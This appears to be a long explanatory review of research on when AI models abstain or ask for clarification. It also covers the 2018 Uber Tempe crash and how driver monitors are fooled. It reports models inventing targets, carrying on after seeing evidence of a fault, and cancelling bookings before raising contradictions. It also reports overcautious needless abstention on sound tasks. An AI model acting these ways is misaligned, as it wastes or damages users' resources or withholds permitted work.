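KnowNo uses a rule outside the language model to decide when to ask. A simpler robot system without such a rule gives a vision-language model a picture and an order, then carries out whatever plan comes back. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (May 2026), Yeke, Temirel and colleagues measured how often such models abstain when they should. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, pairs 1,250 pictures with 6,069 instructions, each faulty in some way. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model made for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%.

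### Eight kinds of faulty instruction

The benchmark assumes a robot with a camera and a gripper but no other sensors and no memory of earlier conversation. The last column of the table pools the answers of all six models.

| Category | Example | Instructions | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | "Give me the rubber duck" (there is no duck) | 1,250 | 41.3% |
| Ambiguous object | "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table" (there are several) | 420 | 2.6% |
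| Incomplete instruction | "Move that over there" (nobody is pointing) | 1,246 | 12.0% |
| Personal preference | "Hand me my favorite drink" | 242 | 25.0% |
| Physically impossible | "Put the keyboard inside the cup" | 50 | 9.3% |
| Missing capability | "Does the orange smell bad?" | 1,067 | 17.9% |
| Contradiction | "Give me the red wooden block without touching it" | 837 | 23.7% |
| False premise | "Turn off the monitor" (it is already off) | 957 | 11.6% |

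The pictures come from five existing robotics datasets, 250 from each. Yeke and colleagues produced the instructions in three stages:

1. A vision-language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lists the objects in a picture with their colour, size, state and location. It also names some objects that would be out of place there.
2. Fixed rules search the list for faults. Two red bowls make "the red bowl" ambiguous, and a keyboard is too large for a cup.
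3. Software puts the objects into one of 171 sentence templates.

Only the first stage uses a model, so anyone can trace why an instruction counts as faulty. But if the model missed a rubber duck behind a box, the benchmark would mark a valid instruction about the duck as faulty.

The researchers used a second model, GPT-5.4 Mini, to classify each answer as acting or abstaining. Refusals and clarification questions both counted as abstaining. They first compared the model's labels with those of four people on 200 answers. It matched the people's agreed labels on 195, so labelling errors can't explain scores this low.

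### Why ambiguous objects were the hardest

GPT-5.4 did not abstain on any of the 420 instructions with an ambiguous object. The models did far better with missing objects, probably because the order names something the picture doesn't show. With several blocks on the table, every word of "move the wooden block" matches something in view, so a model can write a sensible-looking plan without coming across a problem.

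Some of these guesses may have been reasonable, since the benchmark counts a request for a red bowl as ambiguous when there are two identical ones, even if the person wouldn't mind which one the robot brings. But a model that never asks can't be picking out the cases where the choice matters.

Larger models did no better. GPT-5.4 held back on 12.9% of all instructions, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini on 14.2% and the smallest version, Nano, on 12.5%.

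GPT-5.4 Mini, which can be set to reason more or less before it answers, did worse at the medium and high settings. It scored 14.2% with no reasoning and 14.8% at the low setting, but 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. In missing-object cases, it held back 12.7% of the time without reasoning and only 4.6% at the high setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps a model find a workaround instead of recognising that it should stop. They tested the effect of reasoning on only this one small model, but earlier abstention benchmarks had found the same pattern.

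### Picking a target and carrying on

GPT-5.4 failed to abstain 5,289 times, and the researchers used GPT-5.4 Mini to sort these failures by type. In the largest group, of 964 cases, the model picked one plausible target and carried on, for example by moving the block on the right. In another 702, it treated an uncertain identification as certain. In 430, it invented a target, such as a red card that it described picking up and handing over. In 110, it treated a matter of taste as a visible fact, for example by choosing the "ugliest" mug.

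A few groups contain answers that a user might have welcomed. In 287 cases, the model proposed to look for a missing object and then pick it up. According to the prompt, the robot could move around, and Liu and Yang's robot found medicine outside its first view this way. In 137 cases, the model worked around a ban on touching something, for example by pushing a cup with a cloth. That would be a good solution if the cup were hot, but not if the user didn't want it moved.

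Accepting all 424 of these answers would raise GPT-5.4's score only from 12.9% to 19.8%, so disputed cases don't account for most of the failures.

### A prompt that allows abstention

The low scores are partly due to the models' standard instructions, which were to describe "what you would do to complete the task" in an "action-oriented" style, with no mention that the robot could ask or decline. Yeke and colleagues tried adding this option, with a list of situations that call for it. They also tried adding eight examples of good abstention and one of a clear order that the robot should carry out. They tested these changes on 1,000 of the robot's instructions.

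| Prompt (May 2026) | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With a list of reasons to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

A few paragraphs of text in the prompt produced this large improvement, which shows that the models could recognise most of these faults but did not treat them as reasons to stop. The list of reasons also covered the benchmark's eight categories, so the prompt described the test to the models. They might still miss a fault that is not on the list.

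The more serious problem is that the test contained no clear orders, so a robot that answered every instruction with "I can't do that" would score 100%. Yeke and colleagues did not measure how often the new prompt made the models refuse or question orders they should have carried out. We therefore can't tell from the 93.6% whether the models got better at recognising unclear orders or just became less willing to act on any order.

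### AgentAbstain: measuring needless questions as well

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) fills this gap with a benchmark for software agents, which are programs in which a language model works through tools such as email, files or a booking system. The benchmark has 263 pairs of software-generated tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other is the same except for a single fault, such as a missing detail or two records that contradict each other. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it does the sound task and abstains from the faulty one. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act has an expected score of at most 25%.

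The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the faulty ones.

The researchers also tried a prompt much like the one for robots. The strong version listed checks to make before acting and forbade the agent to proceed if any failed.

| Model | Prompt | Faulty tasks right | Pairs right | Needless abstention on sound tasks |
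|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Standard | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| | Strong | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Standard | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| | Strong | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| | Strong | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

The strong prompt helped the two models that had abstained too little, but made Claude Opus 4.7 worse overall. Suppose the rescue leader gives 100 orders, ten of them faulty, and these rates apply. With the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash would handle about three more faulty orders correctly, but would needlessly hold back on five to six more clear ones. Claude Opus 4.7 would handle one to two more faulty orders correctly, but would needlessly hold back on about 20 more clear ones, so the leader would probably switch the prompt off during a flood.

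Liu, Zhang and colleagues separate discernment from reluctance with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals. Let H be the share of faulty tasks on which the model abstains, and F the share of sound tasks on which it abstains. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling faulty tasks from sound ones. A higher c means it takes stronger signs of a fault to make the model abstain.

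For example, a model that abstains on 84% of faulty tasks and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If those rates rise to 93% and 31%, d′ is still about 2 but c falls to −0.5. The model catches more faults only because it abstains more often overall.

This is roughly what happened to Claude Opus 4.7, whose d′ barely moved (1.73 to 1.77) while c fell from 0.01 to −0.65. Gemini 3 Flash did get better at telling faulty instructions from sound ones, with d′ rising from 1.49 to 1.90. The researchers knew their fault categories when they wrote the strong prompt, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of fault.

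### Noticing too late, or noticing and carrying on

An agent can also notice a fault in its instructions too late. In one task, the user asks to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before raising the contradiction, which would leave the traveller without a seat. A drone would make the same mistake if it flew over the school and then asked whether it was allowed to.

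Some faults appeared only after the agent had started work, for example when a tool failed. In 74% of the runs that went wrong in these tasks, the agent had already received the evidence of the fault and went ahead anyway, so better sensors or more searching would not have helped.

The models also refused 63.0% of faulty tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62.0% of those that only asked for a report. Under the expected-cost rule, they should refuse much more often when a task would change something.

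In 17.8% of all runs on faulty tasks, the agent took no harmful action but did not say that anything was wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure. That seems right, because a supervisor watching several machines might not be able to tell whether a silently hovering drone is waiting for an answer or has lost its signal.

### Acting with no readable task

In another 2026 study, *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues removed the order altogether. They took moments from the middle of tasks in three text-based simulations (household chores, science experiments and online shopping), replaced the task description with "xxxx" and kept the record of earlier actions. The prompt explicitly allowed the model to ask a question instead of acting.

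GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the household simulation, 36.7% in the science simulation and 94.6% in the shop simulation. Three Qwen models acted in at least 88% of responses in each simulation. Some responses acknowledged that the task was missing and then proceeded.

The surroundings strongly affected how often GPT-5.6-Sol acted. It acted in 99.7% of responses when the household simulation suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down a book after carrying it to a shelf, but in 28.9% when the model still had to choose an object or a place.

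This is partly defensible, since earlier actions are evidence of a goal. Shared-control software makes the same kind of inference when it helps a hand that is already moving towards a cup. But a robot holding a book between a shelf and a desk can't determine which one the user wants, and a shopping agent that buys whatever is on the screen may spend someone's money on the wrong thing, when either could have asked for the task in one sentence.

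Liu, Lin and colleagues attribute some of the problem to training. Models often learn by imitating recorded examples, and in many recordings the next action is predictable from the situation alone, so a model can do well without using the task description. The researchers trained seven models this way and found that attention to the task description generally fell as training went on. They then gave the models new tasks for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated that action more often late in training than early on.

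Requiring the model to restate its task did not solve this. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. An operator who checked only the restatement would have approved it.

The proposed remedy compares the model's error in predicting a recorded answer when given the right task with its error when given a similar but wrong one. Suppose the errors before training are 1.0 with the right task and 1.5 with the wrong one, a ratio of 1.5. If training cuts them to 0.20 and 0.22, the ratio falls to 1.1. The task description now makes little difference to the prediction, so the method applies a penalty. For one model, Qwen3-8B, this raised average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%.

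### Results from November 2026

The newest models seem to do better, but unevenly. *NFTBench* (November 2026) tests software agents on 213 tasks involving NFTs, which are digital tokens that record ownership. In 13 of the tasks, the agent should ask for clarification. Claude Opus 5.5, released by Anthropic in September 2026, succeeded on 11 of the 13 (85%), while DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash succeeded on six. Both models completed 194 of the 213 tasks overall, so a buyer comparing only total scores would miss this difference.

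With 13 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's success rate runs from about 58% to 96%. Ten of the 15 models succeeded on at most 30% of the clarification tasks that were invented rather than based on real code. These are also text tasks, so the results don't show whether the same models would notice two wooden blocks on a table.

### Rewarding questions that improve the result

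Prompting can make a model ask more questions, but it doesn't teach the model which questions are worth asking. Two studies from October 2026 trained models to ask questions by rewarding them for what those questions achieved.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of a travel agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help with the choice. Asking when the user has to arrive might settle it. CLEAT therefore values a question by how much it improves the outcome:

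value of a question = average result if the model asks − average result if it proceeds

The software estimates this by running the same conversation several times from the same point, with the same simulated user and hidden goal. Suppose a search succeeds 60% of the time if the drone proceeds, 90% if it first asks which bridge the leader means, and 60% if it first asks what colour the canoe is. The question about the bridge then has a value of 0.3, and the question about the canoe has a value of 0. If a test penalises questions, the software subtracts the penalty.

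A small separate model learns to predict these values, and the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The predictor and the agent train together because a question becomes less valuable as the agent learns to manage without it, and more valuable as the agent learns to use the answer. When the researchers stopped updating the predictor partway through training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings they checked.

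Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it beat every other method on average in all ten of their test settings. One of these, IN3, mixes vague and complete requests and tests whether the model asks about the vague ones and carries out the complete ones. Training raised the model's rate of correct choices from 65.7% to 84.0%. This is better evidence that a model can tell unclear requests from clear ones than the robots' 93.6%, because a model that always asked would not score well on IN3. However, all the users were simulated, and real people give vaguer answers and change their minds.

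Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did test their method on people. They trained a model to ask about pictures that a user wants an image generator to produce. The software starts with a detailed description of a photograph, hides between one and 15 details, and turns the rest into a short request. The model questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own version. Its reward is

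reward = hidden details recovered / all hidden details

If the software hid four details and the model recovered three, the reward is 0.75. The model makes 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforces those that score above the average. A detail that anyone could guess from the request raises the reward for every attempt equally, so guessing it doesn't lift an attempt above the average.

Training raised the share of hidden details the model recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail and a simulated user answered every question. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the gain came from asking better questions, not from guessing better.

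In the study with people, 76 participants looked at a picture, wrote a request and answered questions until they chose to stop. With the trained model, they answered 2.81 questions per picture on average instead of 4.90, and the resulting images were closer to the original. Each round took 440 seconds instead of 534, even though the questions were about 21 words longer. A rescue leader might also prefer fewer, longer questions, though perhaps not over a bad radio link.

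The model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask the simulated users, it usually asked too few, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number. Every request in training also had something missing, so the model never practised recognising a complete one. In the study with people, Pranav M R and colleagues had it ask a question every turn until the participant ended the conversation. A leader who gave that system a clear order would still have to answer a question or dismiss it.

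## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and systems that monitor drivers

A clarification question or a warning is no use to an operator who isn't paying attention. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, had the car's sensor data and video of the operator, so its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what happened almost second by second.

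### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving software, radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car was going about 44 mph on a lit road when the woman began pushing a bicycle across it, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Operator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Down, since about 6.0 |
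| 5.2 | Reclassified it as an unknown, stationary object | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and unknown object | Down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified it as a stationary bicycle | Down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified it as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round it | Down |
| 1.2 | Reclassified it as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppressed braking | Down, until about 1.0 |
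| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | On the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control when the operator turned the wheel | On the road |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

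The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because a false alarm might make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but the car didn't alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

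Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to an estimated 35. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and its braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Reaching maximum braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, which was longer than the time left. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase to 20 m/s² each second. Without the delay, that change would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. Immediate full braking, at about 9 m/s² on that road, would in theory have stopped the car in 21 metres, just short of her.

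The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one command over another if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman crossed the road. Even with no response from the driver, its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found on a closed track that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed.

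### What the operator did, and what Uber checked

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator looked down towards her phone for nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes, or 34% of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same road during an earlier lap. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input from her.

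Uber had a camera pointing at the operator throughout. Managers rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. They kept records only of violations, so those records don't show how common phone use was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received an award for her performance.

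Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who logged events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator so it could run more cars. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have noticed the television show.

The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road and the software. It said Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and having no measures against complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the fact that the pedestrian, who had taken drugs, was crossing outside a crosswalk. The limits on emergency braking and the loss of Volvo's safety systems, it found, had made testing riskier.

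The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less when it seldom fails. Attention also tends to fade during long monitoring tasks. This makes Uber's design harder to defend, because the company relied on one person, on a familiar loop at night, to handle the emergencies its software couldn't, and it rarely checked whether she was watching.

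An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop from the time to impact, without allowing for the extra time a braking car takes to reach the same point. Based on stopping distance, the car could still have stopped in time if full braking had begun about 1.1 seconds before impact.

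### Five ways to check attention

Uber's camera only recorded the operator. A driver-monitoring system tries to judge whether the driver is paying attention while the car is moving, using one or more of these methods.

| Method | What it measures | How a driver can fool it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Twisting force on the wheel | Nudge the wheel or hang a weight on it | Eyes on a phone while a hand is on the wheel |
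| Head pose | Which way the face points | Keep the head up and move only the eyes | Downward glances |
| Gaze direction | Where the eyes point | Hold a phone in front of the road, or glance up to restart the timer | A driver whose mind is elsewhere |
| Eyelid closure | How often and how long the eyes are shut | Wear dark glasses that hide the eyes from the camera | A wide-awake driver who is reading messages |
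| Phone detection | Whether a phone appears in the camera's picture | Keep the phone out of the camera's view | Other distractions, such as the car's own screen |

Steering torque is a poor guide to attention because it depends on what the driver's hands are doing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, studied drivers using Tesla's Autopilot. Quartz reported that about half of the attention alerts came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

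Hands-free systems need a camera to monitor the driver. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, uses one on the steering column to track head position and gaze. It counts a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. In 2024, two Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in separate crashes, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a different weakness of the monitoring system in each crash.

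In San Antonio, the driver kept looking away, probably at the navigation screen, with only short glances back at the road. Any such glance could reset Ford's timer. A driver who repeatedly looked away for four seconds and back for one would spend 80% of the time looking away without ever triggering an alert. The NTSB recommended that Ford also detect short distractions that add up. If the car warned drivers once they had looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, it would warn this driver after 12 seconds.

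In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone. Ford's system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, so she could have used the phone without an alert. She had also been drinking, and Ford had not designed the camera to detect impairment or drowsiness. Phone detection might have helped in Philadelphia but not in Tempe, where the operator's phone was out of the camera's view.

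None of the five methods measures whether the driver has taken in what is ahead. A driver can stare at a stopped car while thinking about an argument at work, and the system will record them as attentive. It could check for indirect signs, such as eyes that have stopped moving between the road and the mirrors, but a relaxed driver on an empty road may look much the same. If the system asked the driver to respond now and then, a response would show only that they had noticed the request.

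### From a warning to a controlled stop

Monitoring systems usually respond to inattention in stages. They typically show a message on the dashboard first, then add a chime or vibration if the driver doesn't respond. If that fails, the system may slow the car to a stop with its hazard lights on, and some systems then can't be switched on again for a while. The timing varies a lot. When BlueCruise requires hands on the wheel, its first torque warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input, during which a car at 70 mph covers about 470 metres.

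Both Fords hit vehicles stopped in a highway lane at night, so a controlled stop is much safer if the car can reach the shoulder first.

The right time for a warning depends on how long people need to take over. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, Uber's software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study also responded to warnings in about three seconds on average, according to Malay Mail (2024), usually by nudging the wheel. Nudging a wheel is easier than working out whether to brake or swerve, so people probably need longer when they look up and see an unexpected hazard.

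To prevent the Tempe crash, a simple gaze timer would have had to sound within two seconds of the operator looking down. She looked down about six seconds before impact. Full braking was needed 1.1 seconds before impact, so if she took three seconds to respond, she needed an alert at least 4.1 seconds before impact. A five-second timer like Ford's would have sounded one second before impact, about when she looked up anyway. But a timer strict enough to prevent the crash would interrupt drivers who were changing the temperature or checking a map, and many would learn to ignore it.

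A monitor could have been more useful earlier in the trip. A five-second timer would have detected the 26.5-second look more than 20 minutes before the crash, when Uber still had time to tell the operator to stop driving. After the crash, Uber installed such a system, which sounds a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a manager, who reviews the video. Uber also put a second person back in each car.

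The car must also give enough warning of its own failures. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system performs when its cameras have poor visibility. NHTSA (2026) found crashes in which the system gave no alert about this, or gave one too late for the driver to react. In March 2026, the regulator moved the investigation to a stage that typically precedes a potential recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

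Designers deliberately leave some dangers without a warning. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford worried that signs and bridges would cause false alarms, much as Uber had worried about needless braking. Both Fords were travelling at more than 70 mph, and Ford told NTSB that it wouldn't expect current automatic emergency braking to react reliably in such conditions either. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph limit, so the drivers were responsible for a hazard that the car might not respond to, and they may well not have known this.

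### How drivers adapt to alerts

IIHS followed 14 people for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used a driver-assistance system before. They drove more than 19,300 km with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26%, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Only 16 warnings escalated far enough to lock the driver out of Autopilot.

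IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* explains that many of these drivers had learned the timing of the reminders and responded just soon enough to avoid the next stage. They also took their hands off the wheel sooner after an alert ended. A carmaker that counted only escalations might wrongly conclude that the drivers had become more attentive, when they had learned to nudge the wheel because the system rewarded it.

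In a separate study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 29 volunteers spent a month driving Volvos with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. They were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used it, and were much more likely to check a phone or eat than when driving unassisted. Some became more distracted as they grew used to the system, while others were distracted from the start. The researchers changed the software partway through, and one of them, Reagan, could not say whether this caused the differences between groups, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS Study Highlights Risk Of Using Driver Assistance Technology* (2024).

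These are small studies of two particular systems, so 30% is not a good estimate for drivers in general. Drivers may also choose to use assistance on quiet roads, where they would be more willing to look away even without it. The Tesla result is still hard to dismiss, because within four weeks the same people changed how they responded to the same kind of alert.

### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot because the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that NHTSA examined 956 crashes and set aside more than half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck something. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit software that let drivers use it so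 freely.

The remedy was a software update that added further checks on the driver's attention and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed them from using Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,031,220 recalled cars, of which 2,007,492 (98.8%) had received the update. This high completion rate doesn't show whether drivers paid more attention.

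NHTSA opened another investigation in April 2024 to find out whether the software update worked. It had identified 20 crashes involving updated cars. The update therefore hadn't eliminated the problem, but judging whether it had reduced the crash rate would require knowing how far the cars had driven.

NHTSA also tested cars before and after the update and found no difference in when the driver warnings began. The testers had obscured the camera inside the car, so the result doesn't show whether the warnings changed when the camera has a clear view of the driver. News reports nonetheless made it sound as if the recall had changed nothing. The result may instead mean that a driver could avoid any stricter camera checks by covering the lens.

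Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024) reports that NHTSA also objected because part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. An opt-in is a strange way to prevent misuse, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to opt in. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

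### Rules and ratings in late 2026

*US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026) reports that an EU requirement for a camera that watches the driver's face took effect in July 2026. Such a camera makes gaze monitoring possible, but Ford's crashes show how much depends on the rules for interpreting its images. A driver who looks up every few seconds might satisfy one monitor and fail another that uses the same images.

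Safety ratings can push carmakers further than the law does. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, cannot ban a car that performs poorly, but a bad score can reduce its sales. In March 2026, NTSB noted that Euro NCAP and IIHS had already adopted stricter tests of driver monitoring, and cited them as evidence that the US needed its own requirements. Nearly all of the 14 entries in an earlier set of IIHS ratings received poor marks for driver monitoring, according to Motor1's *IIHS*.

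The US had no federal performance standard for driver monitoring when NTSB made its recommendations. NTSB can't set one itself, so it asked NHTSA to require monitors that minimise disengagement, complacency and misuse in all new cars with partial automation, including hands-free systems. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers could switch the braking off.

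A recent federal standard for automatic emergency braking covers situations like the two Ford crashes, where a car approaches a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. It would give some protection even when the driver fails to look. But NHTSA announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that it is moving to give carmakers two more years to comply.

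Eyes-off systems, unlike hands-free ones, let the driver look away until the car alerts them to take over. Ford plans to offer one in 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). Because looking away is normal in these systems, a gaze timer is no longer a sensible test. The car must instead detect whether the driver is awake and able to take over, and alert them early enough to understand the traffic as well as grab the wheel.

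In October 2026, NHTSA proposed optional cyan lamps to show other road users that an automated system is driving. The lamps would turn off as soon as the car requires a person to take over monitoring, so most current driver-assistance systems couldn't use them (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The proposal would help police tell who is driving, but it wouldn't require the car to check that the person is ready to take over.

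Other US changes concern cars that need no driver. NHTSA moved in June 2026 to drop the brake-pedal requirement for fully automated vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). In July, the agency's head questioned whether driverless cars need any manual controls. NHTSA also plans to ask for public comment on how to test these vehicles. Removing the controls means nobody has to take over in an emergency, but it doesn't help drivers of hands-free cars, who must still watch the road.

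## Drone operators in the laboratory: boredom, overload and automation that adapts

A drone operator can often look away for longer without harm than a driver in a hands-free car, who may have only seconds to notice a hazard, but the operator may have to keep watch all day. Shifts on the Predator, an armed US Air Force drone, can last 12 hours, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, and operators spend most of that time waiting. When something does happen, several vehicles may need attention at once. Researchers have recreated both the long waits and the busy periods in simulators, and have tried to build automation that does more when the operator is overloaded and less when they are idle.

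### Four hours with little to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles planned their own routes while searching for hidden targets. Participants suggested places to search, labelled what the vehicles found and approved attacks on hostile targets. Every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group, the software also prompted them to review its schedule. Thirty people produced complete data. They had phones, books, snacks and a spare screen with internet access, and they knew cameras were recording them.

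Participants spent almost half the time distracted, meaning they paid no attention to the simulation. They also made work for themselves. MIT News reports that the simulation required their input 5% of the time, but they spent 11% of the time working on it.

The best performer paid the most attention. The second-best scored only 1% lower, although he was distracted for almost a third of the session. He spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant, but turned back to his screen about once every 86 seconds. If those checks were evenly spaced, he would have noticed a new event after 43 seconds on average. That was soon enough in a simulation where a vehicle took nearly an hour to cross the map. A real drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover about 650 metres in those 43 seconds.

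The study suggests that distraction did little harm to people who kept checking the screen. MIT News went too far in concluding that operators perform better with a little distraction, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to be distracted or attentive. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, but so was a typical participant. Luck probably affected performance too, since each person had only four targets to find in four hours.

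### Why attention fades

Vigilance is readiness to notice small changes that come at unpredictable times. In the four-hour study, participants found it harder to keep their attention on the screen as the session went on, but they generally reacted faster to the software's prompts, perhaps because of practice.

Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. Some think too little work makes people less alert, which suggests giving a bored operator something to do. Others think watching for rare events is itself demanding and tires people, which suggests giving the operator a rest.

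Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, describe a related dispute about displays. The psychologist Peter Hancock blames the loss of vigilance on the typical laboratory display, which bores people and gives them little control. Real workstations may not have these faults. Joel Warm and colleagues argue that even with a well-designed display, automation makes a loss of vigilance more likely because a person who was steering now only watches.

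In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried to get other people into the second-best performer's habit of checking the screen. Nine students supervised simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, and in one session they heard chimes at a varying rate through wireless headphones. Their scores did not differ significantly between the sessions and were, if anything, slightly lower with the chimes.

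These students were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in the earlier study, so the chimes couldn't improve their attention much. Some found a call for attention confusing when they were already working. The most distracted student looked at the screen more when the chimes were frequent. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. But his score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first, so even this case is weak evidence that they helped.

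### Automation that responds to the operator

The chimes ran on a fixed timetable, whatever the student was doing. In adaptive automation, the system estimates operator state and changes how much of the work it does. This takes four steps:

1. Signal: the system records something related to operator state, such as missed events, heart rate or gaze.
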